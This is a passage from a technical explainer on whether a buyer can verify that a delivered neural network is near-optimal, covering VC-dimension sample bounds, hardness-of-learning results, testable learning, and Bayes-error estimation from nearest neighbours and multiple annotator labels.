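Applying the bound to networks requires their VC dimension. Many networks are built from piecewise-linear units, most commonly the ReLU, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian (2019) proved that such a network with W weights in L layers has a VC dimension of at most about W·L·log W, ignoring constants, and that some networks of that size come close to this limit.

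For a network with 25 million weights (W) and 50 layers (L), W·L·log W is about 21 billion, and its square root is about 146,000. For ε = 0.05, the verifier therefore needs on the order of 58 million labelled examples, while a learner needs on the order of 8.5 trillion.

The real minimum is less certain and may be smaller. The upper limit on the VC dimension d applies to every architecture of that size, but only some reach it, and those with a smaller d have a smaller minimum. The limit also assumes weights of unlimited precision. An architecture's d can't exceed the total number of bits in its weights, so a d of 21 billion would take about 850 bits per weight. Delivered networks typically use 32 or fewer.

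The third is the constant in Mutreja and Shafer's explicit bound, (0.3·√d − 3)/ε², where 0.3 looks too high. The bias between the two cases is 4ε, and the calculation squares it, but the final formula omits the resulting factor of 16. Redoing the calculation gives a constant of about 0.02, although a better choice of bias might raise it somewhat. The bound's dependence on d and ε doesn't change.

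| Weights (25 million, ε = 0.05) | VC dimension at most | √d/ε² | The same, with the constant 0.02 | Learning, d/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited precision | 21 billion | 58 million | 1.2 million | 8.5 trillion |
| 32-bit | 800 million | 11 million | 230,000 | 320 billion |
| 8-bit | 200 million | 5.7 million | 110,000 | 80 billion |

### Why 590 labels can be enough

The hidden-label protocol needs only about 590 labelled examples at this tolerance, for any finite class. Gur and colleagues point out that Mutreja and Shafer's bound does not apply to it because the protocol assumes that every input has one fixed label.

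The proof of the lower bound fails if each of the d inputs has a fixed label. The class can label those inputs in every possible way, so some member matches all the labels. The lowest error in the class is then zero, and checking the delivered network's accuracy is enough to tell whether it is near-optimal.

When labels are random, even an honest prover fails the protocol's check. Making the check more lenient wouldn't help, because a prover that answers with its own coin flips disagrees with half of the verifier's labels whether the real labels are fair or slightly biased. The verifier therefore can't tell the two cases apart by counting mismatches.

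The protocol needs about 440 billion unlabelled inputs for the 8-bit network with 25 million weights, but they aren't what lets it avoid the lower bound.

If the shop added an order number to each record, every order would appear once and have one outcome, but the seller still couldn't know the outcome of an order that only the buyer has seen. Mutreja and Shafer's argument should also carry over to this case, provided that the seller learns only from random examples and the class ignores order numbers. Since no full record ever repeats, neither party can tell fixed labels from random ones. So what matters is whether the prover can obtain the same label that the verifier already holds. It can if the label is the output of a program or a measurement that anyone can repeat. It can't for returned orders, so the √d/ε² bound applies to them.

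### Fitting coin flips on natural data

Mutreja and Shafer's two cases are artificial. No shop's orders are spread evenly over a set that a network can label in every possible way, with labels that are nearly random, so a buyer might reasonably ask for less than a guarantee on every distribution.

Assumptions about the distribution can greatly reduce the data a verifier needs. In one of Mutreja and Shafer's examples, an agent sees random draws from an unknown set of roads between n towns, and has to pick as many roads as possible without using any town twice. If no town has more than a few roads, checking a prover's answer takes on the order of √n draws. If the agent knows that each town has exactly one road, the number of draws does not depend on n. The prover lists the roads, and if 60 draws all appear on the list, the agent can rule out an error of more than 5% with 95% confidence.

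For classifiers, one compromise is testable verification, where only the honest prover's success depends on an assumed distribution of inputs. Bun and colleagues prove a lower bound for this setting that depends on the *Rademacher complexity* of the class instead of its VC dimension. It can be computed by drawing m inputs from the assumed distribution, labeling each with a fair coin flip, and finding the member of the class that gets the largest share, a, of the labels right. The score is 2a − 1, and the Rademacher complexity is the average score over many repetitions. (Bun and colleagues assume that the class contains the opposite of each of its members, so a is never below one half.) A score of 1 means the class can fit any labels on such inputs, and a score near 0 means it hardly beats guessing. Unlike VC dimension, which depends on the most favorable set of inputs anyone could choose,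 Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs that the assumed distribution produces.

The theorem applies when the score on m inputs exceeds 4ε and m is at least C/ε⁴, for some constant C that Bun and colleagues don't specify. The verifier in every testable protocol with a small enough δ then needs on the order of √m examples.

This is again because the verifier learns nothing until it sees repeats. In one possible world, only about m/2 labelled examples ever occur, each a natural input whose label was fixed by a single coin flip. A class that can fit coin flips has a member that does clearly better than 0.5 there. But a verifier with far fewer than √m draws will probably see no example twice, so it cannot tell this world from one with natural inputs and a fresh coin flip for each draw's label, where it must accept an honest prover's function.

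In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained standard image networks on 50,000 pictures with randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned every label. The pictures had ten possible labels instead of two, but the result suggests a score close to 1 for m = 50,000, which satisfies the first condition for any ε below 0.25. The second condition is harder to meet. For ε = 0.05, C/ε⁴ is 160,000·C, so the theorem applies at m = 50,000 only if C is below about 0.3. For ε = 0.1, the theorem applies if C is at most 5, and it then requires only around 220 examples, ignoring constants. The accuracy check takes about 180 at the same tolerance.

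A larger m would give a stronger bound, but the capacity of the network's weights limits m. For ε = 0.05, the score has to exceed 0.2, so the network must match 60% of the coin flips, which uses about 0.03 bits of capacity per label. A network with 25 million 8-bit weights holds 200 million bits, so m can be at most about 7 billion and √m at most about 83,000. An auditor could test how large m can be for a given architecture by training it on natural inputs with random labels. Training may miss the best fit, but any fit it finds gives a valid lower bound on the score, which is all the theorem requires.

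### Comparing only what the class can detect

Bun and colleagues' positive results rest on what they call *fooling distance*. Given a set of yes/no functions, the fooling distance between two distributions is the largest difference in how often any one of the functions outputs yes. Suppose the functions are price cutoffs, and the shop's orders in May and June have the same prices but different colors. The fooling distance between the two months is zero, because each cutoff outputs yes equally often in both. If the set contains every possible function, fooling distance equals total variation distance.

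In Bun and colleagues' protocol for random labels, the verifier uses one function for each network f in the class, equal to 1 when f mislabels an example and 0 otherwise. The fooling distance between the prover's description of the data and the real data is then the largest error the description causes in any network's loss. If this distance is at most ε/2, the protocol gives the full guarantee.

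Bun and colleagues also show that the verifier can reduce this test to a simpler one that looks only at inputs. The verifier estimates the share of examples labelled 1 and then compares inputs against the original class, using about twice as many examples. This reduction turns existing statistical tests into verification protocols, including the ones for intervals and rectangles. The interval protocol's sample of √k/ε² matches Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound in both k and ε. At ε = 0.05, Mutreja and Shafer's protocol needs about 4.5 times as many examples, ignoring constants.

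The saving is much less useful for rectangles, even in two dimensions. The sample size includes k^(6/7) multiplied by a factor of at least (log k)², which outweighs the saving over k until k reaches about 10²⁴. The underlying test's sample size may also grow like 1/ε to a power on the order of 1,000.

A general test that applies to networks checks unlabelled inputs against one known distribution. About m examples are enough if the class's Rademacher complexity on m inputs is at most ε/16. For ε = 0.05, this means that the network in the class that best fits m random binary labels matches at most about 50.2% of them on average. A class that easily fits random labels meets this condition only when m is enormous.

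### Where networks fall between the bounds

For the 8-bit network at ε = 0.05, a verifier provably needs at least about 110,000 labelled examples if the labels are noisy, the guarantee has to hold on every distribution, and the architecture's VC dimension reaches the 200 million limit. The 80 billion examples that are enough for a learner are also enough for a verifier. Nobody has shown where in this range the true requirement lies. Verifying unions of intervals takes a number of examples at the bottom of the corresponding range, and verifying the class that Goldwasser and colleagues built takes a number near the top. Their argument doesn't transfer directly to networks, because it needs a class without the function "always 1", and any ordinary network can compute that function with suitable weights in its last layer.

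The bound that applies to a particular buyer depends on the task:

| Situation | Minimum number of labelled examples |
|---|---|
| The prover can't look up the verifier's labels, and both guarantees must hold on every distribution | On the order of √d/ε² |
| As above, but an honest prover only has to succeed on an assumed input distribution | On the order of √m, if the class fits coin flips well enough on m such inputs |
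| The prover can look up every label | No dependence on d: about 590 are enough for ε = δ = 0.05 |
| Both parties know the input distribution for certain | Neither theorem applies in general, though Mutreja and Shafer's does if the inputs are spread evenly over a set that the class can label in every way |

Many buyers could afford 110,000 labelled examples, and some could afford 58 million, so these minimums don't rule out verifying a network. But there is no known procedure for using 58 million labelled examples to check that a network of this size is near-optimal. Gur and colleagues' protocols cover the whole class, but they need a prover that can search through 2^200,000,000 networks.

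## Whether an honest prover can find and prove the best network

Gur and colleagues' protocols need a prover that can search a whole class of networks. A usable protocol would have to let an honest seller pass with less computation. The seller must find a network whose loss is within ε of the class optimum, know that it is that good, and prove it to the buyer. If honest sellers can't do all three, they fail along with the dishonest ones, and the protocol is no more useful to the buyer than refusing every offer.

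### Finding, knowing and proving

These burdens can be very unequal. Suppose each record is an encrypted message and its label is one bit of the original text. A seller with the key can write down a network that decrypts the messages, but anyone else would have to break the cipher to find one. The network's loss is near zero, so an accuracy check is enough to prove that it is near-optimal.

Suppose the labels are coin flips. Always predicting "returned" is then optimal, and finding that rule takes no computation. But the seller can't easily know that it is optimal, because the labels might follow a pattern that nobody has spotted.

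As with polynomial-size circuits, an efficient prover and an efficient verifier together form an efficient learner. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a class from random examples, no protocol for that class can be efficient for both parties when both have only random examples. A prover that can query labels of its choice may avoid this limit, as in the protocols for sparse functions.

### Training three neurons

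Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* considers a network with n yes/no inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron fires if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a cutoff. Deciding whether any weights and cutoffs fit a given list of examples is NP-complete, so an efficient method for doing it would also solve thousands of other problems efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

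The proof starts from a puzzle called set splitting, which is known to be NP-complete. In shop terms, there are n products and a list of product groups, and the shop must put each product on one of two shelves so that no group ends up entirely on one shelf. Blum and Rivest turn the puzzle into a training set, which here consists of orders described by which products they contain:

- The empty order is labelled "kept".
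- Each order with a single product is labelled "returned".
- For each listed group, the order containing exactly that group is labelled "kept".

If a valid arrangement exists, some network fits every order. Neuron 1 gives weight −1 to the products on shelf 1 and weight n to all others, and fires if the sum exceeds −1/2. Neuron 2 does the same for shelf 2, and the network predicts "kept" if both fire and "returned" otherwise. A single product from shelf 1 gives neuron 1 a sum of −1, so it doesn't fire and the network predicts "returned", and likewise for shelf 2 and neuron 2. Every listed group has products from both shelves, so for each neuron at least one product adds n and at most n − 1 products subtract 1 each. Both sums are positive, so both neurons fire and the network predicts "kept".

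Conversely, suppose a network of this form fits every order. Each single-product order keeps at least one neuron from firing, so we can put the product on the shelf of one such neuron. Both neurons fire on the empty order, whose sum is 0, so both cutoffs are negative. Every product on shelf 1 has a weight at or below neuron 1's cutoff. If a whole group were on shelf 1, its sum would also be at or below that cutoff, because the cutoff is negative, and the network would wrongly predict "returned". The same holds for shelf 2, so the shelves solve the puzzle. Blum and Rivest add three inputs and six examples that force the output neuron to fire only when both hidden neurons do.

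If some weights fit the data, the weights are a short proof that a fit exists. If none do, there is in general no short proof of that, unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, and most researchers think they are not. If weights can have unlimited precision, there may be no short proof even that a fit exists. *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* (Abrahamsen and colleagues) shows that training to a given error is then as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, a problem that probably lies outside NP.

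The hardness applies only to a learner that must return a network with this architecture. For a variant whose output neuron fires when exactly one hidden neuron does, Blum and Rivest found that a single neuron that also receives all products of pairs of inputs can fit any data the network can. Linear programming trains that neuron in polynomial time. A seller may be allowed to deliver such a substitute, so the more relevant hardness results are those that hold whatever kind of model the learner returns.

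### One neuron with noisy labels

A *halfspace* is the rule that a single such neuron computes. If some halfspace labels every example correctly, linear programming finds one quickly, but this approach fails with a little noise.

Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2006 that it can be NP-hard to find a halfspace that does noticeably better than a coin flip, even when another halfspace gets nearly every example right. Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami improved the error bounds under a somewhat stronger assumption, showing that no efficient algorithm can distinguish samples on which some halfspace errs on at most a fraction 2^(−√log n) of the examples from samples on which every halfspace errs on at least 1/2 − 2^(−√log n). For n = 65,536 inputs, these fractions are about 6% and 44%, although the theorem is asymptotic and guarantees nothing for any particular n. Both results apply only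 to learners that must return a halfspace.

Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, removed that restriction. He considers long lists of equations, each specifying whether an odd number of K chosen yes/no variables is true, and assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell random equations from a list in which a single assignment satisfies nearly all of them. If the assignment satisfies every equation, Gaussian elimination finds it, but the problem seems to become hard if the assignment violates even a small constant fraction of them. Under this assumption, there are distributions on which the best halfspace has a loss of, say, 1%, yet no efficient learner does meaningfully better than 50%, whatever kind of model it outputs.

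The argument behind this result compares two kinds of data that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. In one the labels are coin flips, and in the other some halfspace is nearly always right. If a seller with coin-flip data could efficiently prove to an efficient verifier that "always returned" is optimal, anyone could try the same proof on unknown data. It would succeed on coin flips and fail on the other kind, where the rule is far from optimal, which would tell the two apart. So under Daniely's assumption, no efficient seller with only random examples can prove that the rule is optimal, even though finding it took no computation.

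The same obstacle applies to larger networks. Nearly every architecture can represent a single neuron, so its best network has error at most that of the best halfspace. When the labels are coin flips, its best network still has error 0.5.

Daniely's distributions are artificial, and learning is easier when the inputs are well behaved. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) assumes that finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids is hard, as much of modern cryptography does. For arbitrary inputs, its conclusion is about as strong as Daniely's. When the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, getting within ε of the class optimum takes time of about d to the power 1/ε², where d is the number of inputs. This nearly matches the best known algorithm. The time is therefore polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but at ε = 0.05 the exponent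 is on the order of 400.

*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) shows, under a related lattice assumption, that the difficulty remains even for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin.

### Small networks without noise

Learning a network with several neurons can be hard even without noise. Klivans and Sherstov showed in 2006 that if finding the shortest vector in a lattice is hard, so is learning intersections of n^c halfspaces for any constant c > 0, where n is the number of inputs. Daniely and Vardi (2021) note in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* that, under the same assumption, networks with one hidden layer of n^c neurons are therefore hard to learn even if such a network labels every example perfectly.

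Daniely and Vardi show hardness with far fewer neurons, assuming that a certain kind of pseudorandom generator exists. It stretches a short random string into a much longer one that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell from true randomness, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Learning is then hard as soon as the number of hidden neurons grows with the number n of inputs, however slowly. For a fixed number k of hidden neurons, a stronger version of the assumption implies that learning takes at least n^(βk) time for some constant β. A further conjecture allows β = 1/11, so learning a network with 110 hidden neurons would take at least about n^10 time.

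Daniely and Vardi also proved that deeper networks are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, reduced the depth needed for such a result from three hidden layers, by their count, to two. They convert a hard problem on 0/1 inputs into one on Gaussian inputs. The network rounds each input to 0 or 1 according to its sign, and outputs zero wherever the rounding is unreliable. The result rests on a cryptographic assumption, but Chen and colleagues also prove hardness without any assumption for algorithms that use only statistical queries. These algorithms include noisy gradient descent and most methods with proven guarantees for learning networks.

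| Result | Class | Inputs | Label noise | What the learner may output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Rivest | Three step neurons | Worst-case yes/no | None | Only a network of that form |
| Guruswami and Raghavendra; Feldman and colleagues | One step neuron | Worst-case | A small share of labels | Only a halfspace |
| Daniely | One step neuron | Worst-case yes/no | A small share of labels | Anything |
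| Tiegel | One step neuron | Worst-case, or Gaussian for small ε | Arbitrary labels | Anything |
| Klivans and Sherstov | One hidden layer, n^c neurons | Worst-case | None | Anything |
| Daniely and Vardi | One hidden layer with slowly growing width; deeper on Gaussian inputs | Worst-case or Gaussian | None | Anything |
| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden layers | Gaussian | None | Anything |

Letting the prover choose inputs removes some of this hardness but not all. Chen and colleagues report an efficient algorithm that learns any network with one hidden layer of ReLUs from queries, provided the network produced the labels. They also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no such algorithm exists for ReLU networks above some fixed depth.

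Efficient learning is possible in a few cases for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) gave the first algorithm for sums of k ReLUs with positive weights whose running time is polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. Earlier methods were polynomial in only some of these quantities. The new algorithm tolerates random label noise, but not labels that depart from the class in arbitrary ways. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (2026) allows labels that differ somewhat from the same kind of network, with accuracy that depends on how far they differ.

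*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves, under another lattice-related assumption, that learning a network with unrestricted weights is hard when the labels contain even a small amount of Gaussian noise.

### Why success in practice doesn't settle it

Gradient descent trains large networks every day, and an optimist can reasonably say that the hard cases come from cryptography. Nothing suggests that a shop's order data has cryptographic structure. Fitting the training data is often easy too, since Zhang and colleagues' image networks learned even random labels. If the trained network's loss on fresh data is below the buyer's tolerance, that also proves the network is near-optimal.

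But when the loss levels off higher than that, the trainer learns only that this training method stopped improving. Suppose an order has 100 yes/no facts, all independent and equally likely to be true or false. The customer returns it if an odd number of 50 particular facts are true, but chance reverses 10% of the outcomes. A network with one hidden layer can compute this rule, with a loss of 0.1. But the same rule applied to any other set of facts, even one that differs by a single fact, agrees with the labels exactly half of the time. As a result, the averages that gradient descent computes contain almost no information about which way to move.

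A seller could train a thousand networks on these orders, see all of them stall at 50%, and honestly conclude that returns are random. Chen and colleagues base their statistical-query result on such odd-or-even rules, which take exponentially many queries to learn. Daniely and Vardi caution that the statistical-query model includes gradient descent but not stochastic gradient descent, which uses individual examples. For a known set of two or three facts, or a short list of candidates, a seller could also try every possibility.

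Patterns in real tasks are probably less well hidden, but the same doubt remains. If one network levels off at a loss of 20% and someone later trains the same architecture to 15%, the earlier network was not within four percentage points of the optimum, and its trainer had no way to rule that out.

### Testable learning

Many efficient learners work only if the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as the Gaussian. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) points out that it is hard to check whether such a learner has succeeded without knowing the distribution or the lowest error achievable in the model class. In *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022), Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan proposed a way to find a near-optimal model and verify that it is near-optimal.

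A *testable learner* therefore gives the same guarantees as testable verification, but without a prover. With high probability, it either rejects the data or outputs a near-optimal model h, and it accepts if the inputs follow the assumed distribution.

A finite sample cannot directly show that inputs are Gaussian, since some other distribution will always look the same. The usual method instead compares the inputs' *moments*, which are averages of products of inputs, with those of a Gaussian. In a standard Gaussian, for example, the averages of x, x² and x⁴ are 0, 1 and 3. For some degree k, the algorithm works as follows.

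1. It computes the average of every product of up to k inputs in the sample, and rejects if any of them is too far from its Gaussian value.
2. It writes the labels as 1 and −1 and finds the polynomial of degree at most k with the smallest average absolute distance from them.
3. It outputs a rule that predicts 1 when the polynomial exceeds a cutoff, choosing the cutoff that makes the fewest errors.

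The guarantee depends on *sandwiching polynomials*. Suppose every function f in the class lies between two polynomials of degree k whose average gap under the Gaussian is at most 2ε. The average of a polynomial depends only on the moments, so if the data pass step 1, the average gap is at most about 2ε on the real data too. The upper polynomial is then within about 2ε of f on average.

Let f be the best function in the class. Its average distance from the labels is 2·L(H), because each mistake counts as 2. The upper polynomial's distance is at most 2·L(H) + 2ε, and step 2 finds a polynomial at least as close. The best cutoff for that polynomial gives a rule whose loss is at most half the polynomial's distance, and so at most L(H) + ε. This works without finding f, because every function in the class has such a pair of polynomials.

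The output is a polynomial rule instead of a network, but it can still certify a delivered network. The guarantee L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε implies L(H) ≥ L(h) − ε. An accuracy check does not provide this lower bound on the lowest loss in the class. If the polynomial rule has a loss of 0.22 and ε = 0.05, no network in the class has a loss below 0.17, so a delivered network with a loss of 0.20 is within 0.03 of the best.

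The seller could also do the fitting for the buyer. Step 2 is a linear program, and every solved linear program has a *dual solution* that lets anyone check the answer by arithmetic. The buyer would check the moments and the dual solution on its own sample, so this protocol would meet all three burdens. But the buyer's table would still have a column for every product of up to k inputs.

*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) notes that k has to be on the order of 1/ε² for halfspaces. With 100 inputs and ε = 0.05, taking k = 400 gives about 10^107 columns. The paper obtains a lower degree by requiring a relative instead of an absolute error in the sandwich, but it also assumes that each label is wrong with probability at most some constant below one half.

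For halfspaces, confirming that a classifier is near-optimal adds little to the time needed to find it. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's first algorithm took time of about n to the power 1/ε⁴, where n is the number of inputs. Later work reduced the exponent to about 1/ε². *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) notes that this matches the exponent for ordinary learning under the Gaussian distribution.

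For convex sets, however, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that algorithms can learn under the Gaussian distribution in time of about 2^√n, but that testing and learning together takes time of about 2^n. For n = 100, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps compared with 10^30. An honest seller could easily find a near-optimal convex set and still be unable to show this way that it is near-optimal.

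### From single neurons to networks

A network whose first layer contains k step neurons can only output a function f of k halfspaces, however many layers come after. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) reduced the polynomial degree needed for such functions at ε = 0.1 from exponential in k to about k⁵. The proof bounds f above and below by two functions that change gradually near its boundary, then approximates those with polynomials. For ten neurons the degree is still on the order of 100,000, and the running time is about d^(k⁵).

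The original definition also allows a testable learner to reject data that differ only slightly from the Gaussian. Klivans and colleagues' polynomials work for a *tolerant* version of the definition, which requires the learner to accept inputs close to the assumed distribution. For a single neuron, *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* gives one algorithm that accepts a whole family of distributions. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) sketches testable learners for inputs whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

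*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) allows any input distribution under which events that are rare for a Gaussian are also rare, such as a Gaussian shifted away from zero. Its algorithm cuts the space into thin strips, within which the data match the Gaussian's moments in every direction that the strip does not restrict.

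The guarantee is looser, with a loss of at most (1 + c)·L(H) + ε for a constant c that the user chooses, but the exponent of d doesn't depend on ε. For functions of k halfspaces, the exponent is about k⁵/c⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about 512 for two neurons and c = 0.5.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for learning networks with several layers of smooth or ReLU neurons. The learner gets labelled training data and unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. It assumes almost nothing about that setting, and must either reject or output a model that predicts well there. The algorithm relies on polynomials that stay close to the network at every point within a certain radius. It tests whether polynomials that are small on average on the training inputs are also small on the new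 ones, so that a good fit on the training data carries over to the new setting.

The running times depend on the training inputs. In the table, d is the number of inputs, k the number of neurons in the first hidden layer, t the number of weight layers, and M a bound on the size of the labels. The network's weights must stay within constant bounds.

| Network class | Training inputs within a ball of radius 1 | Training inputs with Gaussian-like tails |
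|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoids (smooth steps) | Polynomial in d, M and 1/ε | d^poly(k·log(M/ε)) |
| A single ReLU | poly(d, M)·2^O(1/ε) | d^poly(k·log M/ε) |
| Sigmoid networks with t layers | poly(d, M)·2^O((log 1/ε)^(t−1)) | d^poly(k·log M·(log 1/ε)^(t−1)) |
| Networks whose neurons have slope at most 1, including ReLUs | poly(d, M)·2^Õ(k^1.5·2^(t−1)/ε) | d^poly(k·2^(t−1)·log M/ε) |

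The polynomial time in the first row is the strongest result here for anything resembling a standard network, but the guarantee is weaker than near-optimality. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure loss as the root of the average squared error. They bound the returned model's loss by the lowest loss on the training data, plus the lowest combined loss that one network achieves on both data sets, plus ε. If the best network has a loss of 0.1 on each data set, the returned model may have a loss of 0.3 + ε. The bound also relies on the stated assumptions about the training inputs.

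### What separates these classes from deployed networks

The last row of the table includes ordinary deep ReLU networks, but only formally. For a network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer and ten weight layers, with ε = 0.05 and ignoring constants and logarithms, the exponent is 1,000^1.5 × 2⁹ × 20, or about 320 million. Such a network has about nine million weights, which at 8 bits each gives 2^72,000,000 possible networks, so the bound is far worse than trying them all.

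The polynomial-time result applies only to one hidden layer of sigmoids with bounded weights. In the results that certify near-optimality, the exponents are already in the hundreds for two neurons with step activations. Faster algorithms may exist for particular architectures, but the lower bounds for a single neuron limit the speed of any algorithm that must handle arbitrary labels.

The assumed distributions are as far from practice as the running times. The shop's records would fail a test for Gaussian data. For example, a yes/no fact that is true for 1% of orders, rescaled to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, has an average fourth power of about 98, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Photographs and text are also far from Gaussian. Broader tests accept more kinds of data, but nobody has shown that natural data pass a test strong enough to certify a deep network. Until someone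 does, an honest seller would fail the data test before the buyer looked at the network.

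## Whether the lowest possible error can be estimated from data

Testable learners bound the loss of the best network by fitting a richer model to the data. A buyer could also estimate how predictable the labels are without fitting a model. If orders with the same record are sometimes returned and sometimes not, every prediction rule makes mistakes. A network that makes few more mistakes than the minimum must be close to the best network of any architecture.

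Let p be the probability that an input has label 1, given everything in the record. The best prediction is the more likely label, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The *Bayes error*, L*, is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all inputs, and no function can have a lower loss. Suppose half of the shop's orders have a 4% chance of being returned and the other half have a 30% chance. Always predicting "kept" is then optimal, and the Bayes error is (4% + 30%)/2 = 17%.

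### From the Bayes error to the class optimum

Every member of any class H has a loss of at least L*, so L* ≤ L(H). Suppose the buyer has a number ℓ ≤ L*, and the seller's network satisfies L(h) ≤ ℓ + ε. Then L(h) ≤ L* + ε ≤ L(H) + ε, so the network is ε-good against every class, and nobody has to search through networks to establish this. In the shop above, a network with a loss of 20% is within three percentage points of the best possible. The rule that a loss below ε always implies near-optimality is the special case ℓ = 0.

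The test is harder for an honest seller to pass than a comparison with one class. If the best price rule has a loss of 12% and the Bayes error is 3%, a seller who delivers that rule is still nine points above the Bayes error. When the input determines the label, for example when the label is whether a program halts within a thousand steps, the Bayes error is zero, so the test only requires a low loss. The approach can therefore help only where labels are partly random and the network's loss is close to the Bayes error.

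An estimate of the Bayes error that is too low may lead the buyer to reject a good network, while one that is too high may lead the buyer to accept a bad one. Soundness therefore requires an estimate that is almost never too high. Suppose the true Bayes error is 5% and the estimate is 17%. A network with a loss of 20% then seems to be within three points of the best possible, although another network might do 15 points better.

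### Nearest neighbours

The *nearest-neighbour rule* gives each new input the label of the most similar example in a labelled sample. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, related its loss to the Bayes error. When the sample is extremely large, the neighbour is nearly identical to the new input, so its label is in effect a second independent draw with the same p. The two labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals 2r(1 − r) if r stands for min(p, 1 − p). The average of r is L*, and the average of r² is at least the square of that average. The rule's loss N therefore satisfies N ≤ 2L*(1 − L*), which rearranges to

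L* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2N))/2.

If the nearest-neighbour rule has a loss of 10%, the Bayes error is at least about 5.3%, so a network with a loss of 7% is within 1.7 percentage points of optimal.

The inequality holds only in the limit of infinite data. With a finite sample, the neighbour may differ a lot from the new input, which usually raises N and pushes the lower bound above the true Bayes error. *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* gives a finite-sample version that adds a term to the upper limit on N. A buyer would have to know that term to subtract it from N.

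The formula's estimate can be far too high, as it is for the odd-or-even orders from the previous section, which have 100 yes/no facts each and 10% of outcomes reversed by chance. In a sample of a million orders, the one most similar to a new order still differs from it in about 26 facts. Their outcomes match only about half the time, so N is about 50% and the formula gives a Bayes error of about 50%, when the true value is 10%. A seller whose networks all stalled at 50% error could use this estimate to certify them as optimal.

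A larger sample brings the neighbour closer, and the buyer doesn't have to label all of it. To measure the rule's loss, the buyer can pick a random order, find its neighbour in a large unlabelled pool, and look up only those two labels. In *Active Tolerant Testing*, Blum and Hu (2017) study a similar way to save labels for nearest-neighbour methods, using a few labels to estimate how well a method would perform if the whole pool were labelled. But the distance to the neighbour shrinks very slowly in high dimension, and halving it from 26 facts to 13 would take about 150 trillion orders.

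### Several labels for the same input

Estimating the lowest possible error, or Bayes error, doesn't require neighbouring inputs if the same input can receive more than one label. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) use *soft labels*, which give the probability p of a positive label for each input, and average min(p, 1 − p) over the sample. With exact soft labels, about 4,600 inputs are enough to estimate the Bayes error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many features each input has. The method needs no model and doesn't use the inputs themselves, so a hospital could apply it to doctors' stated confidence without sharing patient records.

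Exact probabilities are rarely available, so Ishida and colleagues replace p with the share of several annotators who choose label 1. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this can only lower the estimate on average, provided the annotators' answers are independent draws from the true label distribution. Suppose p = 0.8 and two people label the input. They disagree with probability 0.32, in which case the input contributes 0.5 to the estimate. Otherwise it contributes zero, so its average contribution is 0.16 instead of 0.2. An estimate that is too low is safe for the buyer, and it becomes more accurate with more annotators.

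Two labels per input are enough for a valid certificate. Their true disagreement rate is exactly the average of 2p(1 − p), so the Cover–Hart inequality applies to it without assumptions about neighbours or infinite samples. If the buyer has two people label each of about 3,500 random inputs and they disagree on 10%, the true rate is probably at least 9%, which implies a Bayes error of at least 4.7%. Both labels must be independent draws from the process that produces the labels in D. The shop can't get two such labels for returned orders, because each order has only one outcome.

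### When annotators disagree for other reasons

Ishida and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They used CIFAR-10H, a version in which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images. They grouped the ten categories into two classes in four different ways, such as animals against artifacts, and compared the estimated Bayes error with the test errors of four networks. The most accurate network, a Vision Transformer, had a lower error than the estimate in all four cases, which should be impossible.

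They first suspected that the network had benefited from test images that also appear, or nearly appear, in its training data. But its error was still below the estimate on a newly collected test set. The better explanation is that the original labels carried information that the CIFAR-10H annotators couldn't see. The original dataset's creators found images by searching for the category names, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels and had people filter out mistakes. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken images, so some of their disagreement came from blur.

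When Ishida and colleagues instead scored the Vision Transformer against labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers, its error equaled or slightly exceeded the estimate. The estimate was therefore reasonable for predicting a random annotator's answer but wrong for predicting the original label. A buyer who used it for the original labels could have certified a network as optimal even though the Vision Transformer had a lower error.

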